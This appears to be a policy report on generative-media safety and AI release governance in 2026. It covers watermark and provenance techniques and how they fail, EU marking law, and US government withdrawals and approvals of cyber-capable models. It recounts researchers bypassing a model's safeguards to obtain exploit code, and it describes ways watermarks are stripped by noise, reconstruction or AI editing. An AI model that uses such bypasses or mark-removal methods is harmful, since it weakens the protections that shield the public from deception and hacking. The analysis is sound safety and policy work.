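The reading voice carries little risk of impersonation because the customer cannot upload a voice sample. The main risk is unintended harm. For example, a blind user who hears "fifteen milligrams" instead of "fifty" could take the wrong dose, so testers should check numbers and medicine names in particular.

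The patient could lose her voice a second time if the company closes the service, as OpenAI closed Sora. Reviewers should ask whether she can keep a working copy and who will control the voice after her death, since a relative might want to hear it again and she might not have wanted that.

The phone agent raises questions that have little to do with copying a voice, and European rules now address some of them. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the European Commission's final guidelines cover a duty for AI agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. One announcement at the start of a recording or broadcast is not enough if listeners may miss it. A review would have to test whether people understand the announcement, including some who are old or hard of hearing.

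The cloning service needs the consent checks, customer tracing and probably a filter for familiar scam scripts. The reading voice was low-risk mainly because its sample was fixed, so a clean safety record for it would be almost no evidence that the cloning service is safe.

The company can still do some work once for all four products, such as measuring how well the model handles different languages and whether a watermark can still be detected after the audio passes through a phone line. It should leave decisions about consent to the product reviews. Banning cloning in the model itself would stop some fraud, but the patient would lose the one product that restores her own voice.

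A developer that publishes a model's weights won't know what people build with them, so it cannot review each product. Its reviewers have to assume that somebody will build the cloning service without the checks.

### How SynthID and C2PA records work

A provenance mark looks like an ideal safeguard to share between models because a developer can mark every picture without having to define which ones are harmful, as a filter requires. Two marking techniques are widely used.

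*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. One neural network makes small changes to a finished picture, and another looks for those changes later. The generator doesn't have to change, so Google can use the same system with any image model. By October 2025, SynthID had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. The watermark can also carry a short message, which lets Google serve different models and users with one system.

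Text has no pixels to adjust, so it needs a different watermarking method. Google DeepMind says that SynthID marks text by slightly shifting the probabilities with which a language model picks each token (a word or part of a word). The company uses the SynthID name for its marks on text, images, video and audio, but developers of a new kind of model may have to invent a new method.

C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a standard for attaching signed records to files. A camera, editing program or generator adds a record of where the file came from and what happened to it. A cryptographic signature ties the record to the file's exact contents, so anyone can detect tampering.

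That precision is also its weakness. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) notes that resizing a picture, taking a screenshot or uploading it to a platform can remove the record or break the link. Gowal and colleagues add that people often strip such records by accident.

A developer can add a watermark carrying a key that a checker uses to look up the lost record. Another option is a fingerprint, a code that software computes from the content and compares with a registry. Fingerprints work on old pictures that nobody marked, but a large registry causes false matches. If the chance of a false match is one in ten million per comparison, roughly one in ten searches through a registry of a million pictures would attach the wrong history to a picture.

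### How often marks survive

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested openly available watermarks and fingerprints, but not SynthID, on images, audio and video after routine changes such as compression, resizing and cropping. In one set of altered images, at least one of the two methods worked on 69% of the copies.

Fingerprints recovered more of the audio, but watermarks recovered more of the video, so a company that chose its method from image results alone could easily choose badly for its speech model.

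The two methods can also interfere with each other. Adding a watermark changed one standard fingerprint so much that 62% of images no longer matched their own entry. Detectors for TrustMark, a family of watermarks, also gave false alarms on between 5.9% and 15.3% of images that had no watermark. The researchers recommend checking for the particular message a watermark should contain, instead of accepting any sign of one.

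AI editing damages a watermark much more than compression does. An editing model may redraw the whole picture, and *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) notes that this can happen even when nobody is targeting the watermark. A user who only wants a sunnier background could therefore remove a watermark without knowing it existed.

*Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) tests a research watermark trained to survive edits that keep the main content. Its developers had an editing model replace the main subject, the scene or the action in pictures from 180 prompts. Among the pictures where the detector had originally found the watermark, it found it again in only 22% to 26% after these edits, compared with 95% after a simple background clean-up.

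The 22% to 26% detection rate is only slightly above the detector's false-positive rate. The researchers had set the detector to wrongly flag about 20% of unmarked pictures, so it would have flagged about a fifth of the edited pictures even if editing had removed every trace of the watermark.

If an edit gives a picture a new subject, the result is arguably a new picture, and the editing program should mark it. This doesn't help when someone edits a marked picture with a private copy of a model that adds no marks.

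Small losses also build up. If a mark has a 95% chance of surviving each edit, and the edits are independent, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten. Few researchers have measured whether real marks do better or worse than this.

The evidence for Google's own watermark is more encouraging but harder to check. Gowal and colleagues report that the version they offer to partners beat other watermarks in quality and in resistance to common changes. They set every detector to a false alarm rate of 0.1%, far stricter than 20%. They write that perfect security is impossible and that they aim to make attacks difficult and expensive.

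A determined attacker can try to remove a watermark in several ways. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof that adding noise to a picture and then reconstructing it removes invisible watermarks in the pixels. Their own watermark tests covered only routine changes, so the results are better evidence of how watermarks hold up against careless users than against hostile ones.

Evidence is thinnest for video and for sound other than speech. The main benchmark for video watermarks used clips from three generators and no camera footage, so it is a poor guide to false alarms on real news footage. Developers tested two of the leading audio watermarks mainly on speech because they were worried about voice cloning, so a music company would have to run its own tests.

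### What a mark can and cannot prevent

A fake news video does harm because people believe it, so a newspaper that finds a watermark before publishing can avoid misleading its readers. But a watermark helps only if somebody checks for it in time, and a person on the phone has no easy way to check a caller's voice. A missing watermark proves very little, because the clip might come from a camera or from a generator that doesn't add watermarks.

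A sexual picture of a real woman humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake. An "AI-generated" label might stop her colleagues from thinking she posed for it, but they will still have seen it. A watermark might help police find the company whose model made the picture, but only after the harm has happened.

European law reflects this difference. The European Commission describes its marking and labelling duties as a response to "risks of deception and manipulation". The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the separate ban on AI systems that make intimate material without consent covers images, video and audio. The European Union's list of examples of suitable safeguards for that ban includes cleaning the training data, training models to refuse, filtering, and detecting abuse, but not marking.

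Biological misuse is further still from the problem that marks address, since a toxin is just as poisonous if its gene has a watermark.

Provenance marks carry over fairly well from images to video and speech, though the techniques differ, but they are much less useful against harms other than deception. A review that counts a watermark as a safeguard should therefore name the harm it is meant to reduce. Otherwise, a developer might report the same watermark as protection against both election fakes, where it is useful, and sexual deepfakes, where it does very little.

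### Marking and labelling in the European Union

The EU's AI Act splits the duty to disclose AI-generated content between providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally. Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest. A newspaper can leave the label off such a text if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility, but the provider must still include the hidden mark.

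Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add marks. According to iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026), a Polish report published on 2 December, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are €35 million or 7% for breaking the ban on intimate deepfakes.

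The law requires solutions that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible, but leaves the choice of technique open. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, judges that no existing solution meets all four criteria. Measured results for open watermarks and fingerprints support that view.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives providers a voluntary way to comply. Providers who follow it combine signed records with an invisible watermark because, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, no single technique is currently enough. They must also give the public a free way to check for their marks. The Commission lists 95 signatories to the providers' section, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and the voice-cloning company Resemble AI.

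A fact-checker has to upload a suspicious picture to each company's detector in turn. Signatories have promised a common solution by 2 February 2027. It could be a shared system that sends each query to the right detector, or a public signal in the file that shows which detector to use. Google is already working with Apple, ElevenLabs, OpenAI and other companies, according to Massin (2026) in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*.

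The duty to label leaves a large gap in protection against the misuse of likenesses. IPTC notes that the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who makes a fake video of a colleague to amuse friends may therefore have no duty under these rules to label it, though the company that supplied the generator must mark it. Other laws may still forbid the video.

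The duty to mark has a gap for published weights. Reed Smith reports that the Commission's guidelines apply the rules to complete open-source AI systems but not to components, such as a model on its own. A developer that posts only weights may therefore have no duty to add a mark, while a company that turns them into an app does. According to the law firm PLMJ, the Code recommends building the watermark into the model. That would at least mark pictures made by people who download the weights and use them unchanged.

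## Who decides that a model may be released

Until June 2026, American developers normally decided for themselves when to release a model. That month, an order from the US government led Anthropic to withdraw two language models, and OpenAI limited the launch of another at the government's request. By December, six companies had promised to hire outside auditors, but nobody had explained what would happen if an auditor objected to a release.

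### Advising, testing, approving and forbidding

People can influence a release in four ways, and a developer can ignore some of them much more easily than others.

| Power | Who usually has it | What happens if the developer disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Outside specialists and some internal committees | The developer can ignore the advice |
| Testing | Internal teams, outside evaluators, auditors and government laboratories | The developer can release the model anyway, though a published report may embarrass it |
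| Approving | The developer's executives or launch committee | The team has to change the model or give up the release |
| Forbidding | Governments, through laws and orders | The developer has to comply or challenge the decision |

One organisation can have several of these powers. The US Department of Commerce, for example, tests models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and also issues export controls. An official's request to delay a launch is formally only advice, but a company will probably take it more seriously if the same government could forbid the launch.

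### The restricted releases of 2026

The best-known cases of 2026 all involved language models that were good at finding security flaws in software. Claude Mythos and Claude Fable are Anthropic's models.

| Model and start of the limit | Who imposed it | Who had access | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Selected government and technology partners | The public got Fable 5, a more heavily protected model, on 9 June |
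| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | The US government | Nobody at first | Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back from 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | About 20 customers | OpenAI released it widely on 9 July |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Google | Trusted cybersecurity defenders | Google released it widely on 13 October |

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on its own initiative. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic gave the model to companies that maintain critical infrastructure so they could find and fix their own flaws. Anthropic's warnings about the model's hacking abilities also alarmed officials in Washington.

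### The June executive order

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to set up a review with three parts:

1. The government would develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
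3. Developers could volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and to choose those partners together with it.

Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the period was 90 days in an earlier draft. The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. If the government took all 30 days and the partners then had the model for two weeks, the public would get it after about six weeks.

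The order's section on model releases does not authorise any mandatory licence. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order voluntary in form but says it builds significant government machinery for reviewing models before release. Another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the government used one of those powers ten days later.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

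Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is for general use and has strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is only for trusted partners doing defensive work.

Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order was an export control, a restriction on supplying technology to foreigners, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this use of export controls as an escalation.

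The government's letter did not give details of its concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write that code. If that is right, the bypass added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do.

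Anthropic had an interest in that result, but an outsider reached a similar one. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research. He found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, a 2026 Associated Press report on the ABC News website.

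Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. So the government had in practice approved a commercial model less than a month after an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement.

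### GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon

GPT-5.6 came in three versions, of which Sol was the most capable. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company had shown the government its plans and, at the government's request, was starting with a small group of partners whose identities it had shared with the government. The Associated Press described the partners as approved by the administration. That would give the government more power than being told who the partners were, because officials who approve a list can also remove names from it.

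Sol did not reach the highest level of hacking risk in OpenAI's safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some components of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI still thought a phased release was sensible because such tests cannot cover every way people might combine the model with other tools.

The Commerce Department approved the wider release after more testing, according to an Axios report cited in Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive". Altman's comments are some evidence that the review was useful, but outsiders can't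 judge whether the changes made the model safer without knowing what they were.

Digital Journal reported that Google itself decided to restrict Argon because of safety concerns. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala) reported that Google planned to give paying API customers and AI Ultra subscribers access next, but had given no date for a general launch. Thirteen days later, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. In Google's Gemini app, Pro and Ultra subscribers got access, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026).

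### The case for government approval

A developer earns money from a release, while many of the people a cyberattack would hurt have never bought its products. That is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to the developer's employees. A government can also test a model using classified knowledge of how attackers work.

A government can also apply the same rule to every company. A developer that holds back a dangerous model may lose customers to a rival that releases one, so each has a reason to release. If all of them need approval, a careful developer loses much less by waiting.

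Anthropic objected to the June directive but accepted part of this case. It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive had frightened Washington about Mythos, but agreed that the model had advanced hacking abilities.

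### The case against it

OpenAI cooperated with the GPT-5.6 review but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". It objected mainly that the delay keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI also loses sales during a delay, but the Fable 5 case supports its argument. Defenders lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, while attackers could still use other models that found the same flaws.

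Stamos said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the directive had a factual basis. He also thought it undermined the government's aim of staying ahead of China, because the directive did not affect Chinese models.

Anthropic's objection was about the standard. Testers can get past some of the safeguards on any current model, so a government that recalls a model over one narrow bypass could recall all of them. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has started drafting a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The proposal scores four things:

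- how far the bypass takes a user beyond what existing tools allow
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily somebody could find out about it

The first measures added risk, and the Amazon technique would score low on it if Anthropic's tests are right. A scale agreed in advance would give companies and officials a shared basis for deciding when to act. But the companies drafting this one would also be subject to it, so someone else should set the score at which a model must be withdrawn.

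Secrecy makes any standard harder to judge. In September, 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, wrote to Trump asking the administration to publish its review framework. The letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepted that the government might need to keep parts of it confidential. But it warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

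*Fable's Return and Fallout* raises the same worry and argues that if governments intervene at all, the process should be predictable. It also predicts that countries cut off from American models will build their own or find other suppliers. The article discloses that one of its contributors serves on Amazon's board.

An approver with secret criteria can also punish a company it dislikes. In February, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without safeguards against its use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. That dispute does not show that the June directive was retaliation. But if the government had published its standard, outsiders could have checked whether it treated Anthropic like other companies.

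Most of these objections apply to approval without clear rules. A law could meet many of them by requiring a published standard, written reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal. Such a law would not remove the risk of regulatory capture, because large companies can afford to prepare for a demanding review and small ones often can't.

### Outside testers and auditors

Outside testers can check a developer's claims without giving the government control over the release. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess its models during training instead of only before launch (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Problems are easier to fix during training, but a model can gain abilities later in the process, so somebody still has to test the finished version.

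OpenAI was talking to groups including METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, but it had not named a partner or set terms of access. Ten days earlier, Altman had promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found. The later announcement mentioned office access only as a possibility for the most sensitive work. The right to publish is the most important of these promises, because testers who cannot stop a release have little other influence over it.

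Anthropic named an evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A firm with that much business at stake may hesitate to publish a damaging result. Anthropic acknowledged the problem and wrote that the money should come from a shared fund or from governments, but that neither source of funding exists yet.

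The White House has also asked for outside audits. On 29 September, Trump and technology executives agreed on voluntary safety standards that included them, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The agreement had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. A Reuters report, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives the dates:

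- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce how it plans to introduce internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is keeping to the agreement.

These commitments are still voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, then release several models before the auditor reports on any of them.

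*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* compares three groups that could decide how widely a model should be available. Developers can decide quickly, but nobody independent checks them. Regulators have more authority but tend to use slow, crude rules. The paper favors independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, which would certify models against published tests. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays is much less independent than such a body.

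### What EU law requires before a release

The EU's AI Act does not require a developer to get a regulator's approval before putting a general-purpose model on the market. The developer must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has also required developers of models with "systemic risk" to carry out adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and hacking, and report serious incidents. Constantin contrasts Anthropic's Accenture deal with European conformity assessment, in which the assessors have no commercial stake. But that assessment applies to certain high-risk AI systems, while the Act leaves developers of general-purpose models responsible for the testing.

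Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can still ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary. This power is a little like the one the US government used against Anthropic, but it is part of a published law, so a developer can read its duties in advance.

The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A rough estimate for a language model is:

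training calculations = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data

A model with 9 billion weights, about the size of the re-uploaded VibeVoice speech model, would have to be trained on about 185 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. That is more than ten times what Meta used to train the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The estimate is less exact for speech, but a voice cloner that runs on a good desktop computer will almost certainly fall below the threshold, however convincing its voices are. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but convincing voices alone are unlikely to meet criteria written for large-scale harm.

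### Speech, image and video models

The American order's test covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a speech model that can imitate anyone's voice but cannot hack a computer would never become a covered frontier model. Neither would a specialised protein-design model, even though biological weapons are a national security risk.

The December commitments also focus on other dangers. The internal controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, and would not address sexual deepfakes. An auditor with a broad contract could examine how Google's or OpenAI's video tools treat people's likenesses, but the published commitments do not require this. None of the six companies specialises in speech, images or video, so firms that do, such as ElevenLabs and Speechify, are not covered.

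Governments mostly act on media models after release. The EU now bans systems for making intimate images without consent and requires marks on synthetic content, but no official has to approve a voice cloner before it goes on sale. Britain's Ofcom could not examine whether xAI should have released Grok's image editor. In practice, usually only the developer approves such a model, and the people whose faces and voices it can copy have no say.

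The MAIAM proposal would cover more kinds of model because its rules also depend on what a model is for. A specialised tool for biological design or mass communication would face stricter access rules than a general-purpose model with similar abilities. The proposal might therefore cover a generator used for political propaganda, but it could still leave out a tool for faking one private person's voice.

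A consumer protection agency could repeat Consumer Reports' cloning test on each new speech product, run a similar test of image and video generators with photographs of consenting adults, and publish the results. These tests would take days, and a legislature could require a developer to pass them before selling the product. This would be much simpler than sending every speech model to the NSA for 30 days. The NSA's hacking tests would not check for consent, so small developers would wait a month for no benefit.

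The signatories to the September letter, including the National Association of Voice Actors, asked the government to publish its framework but did not ask for it to cover voice cloning.

### Who pays for early access

When a developer gives selected firms early access to a model, their rivals have to compete without it. The chief executive of the software company MagicPath AI said he had been testing GPT-5.6 "for months" before its public release, according to Axios. Another tester, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, wrote that the model had led him to use computer control a hundred times as much and that losing access was painful. Early testing is normal in the software industry, but it is harder to justify when a government helps decide who gets access.

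Early access for defenders is easier to justify, although its value to everyone else depends on who receives it. A company that maintains a widely used browser can send a repair to all its users when it finds a flaw, but if a large bank uses the model to check its own network, most of the benefit stays with the bank. The executive order partly addresses this problem by setting up a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs and directing officials to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

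Outsiders cannot easily check whether such organisations are getting access. OpenAI did not name its roughly 20 approved customers when the GPT-5.6 preview began. In July, Google limited its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model to governments and trusted partners without publishing how it would choose them, as TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reported. A small hospital that wanted to apply would not know whether it qualified.

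Foreign customers could also become easier to cut off. In June, Americans lost access to Fable 5 too, because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If companies build these checks, a future order could cut off a hospital in Nairobi while leaving American users connected, and the government would hear far fewer complaints from American voters.

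There is much less reason to give chosen firms early access to a voice cloning tool, because a bank can stop verifying customers by voice without using the tool.
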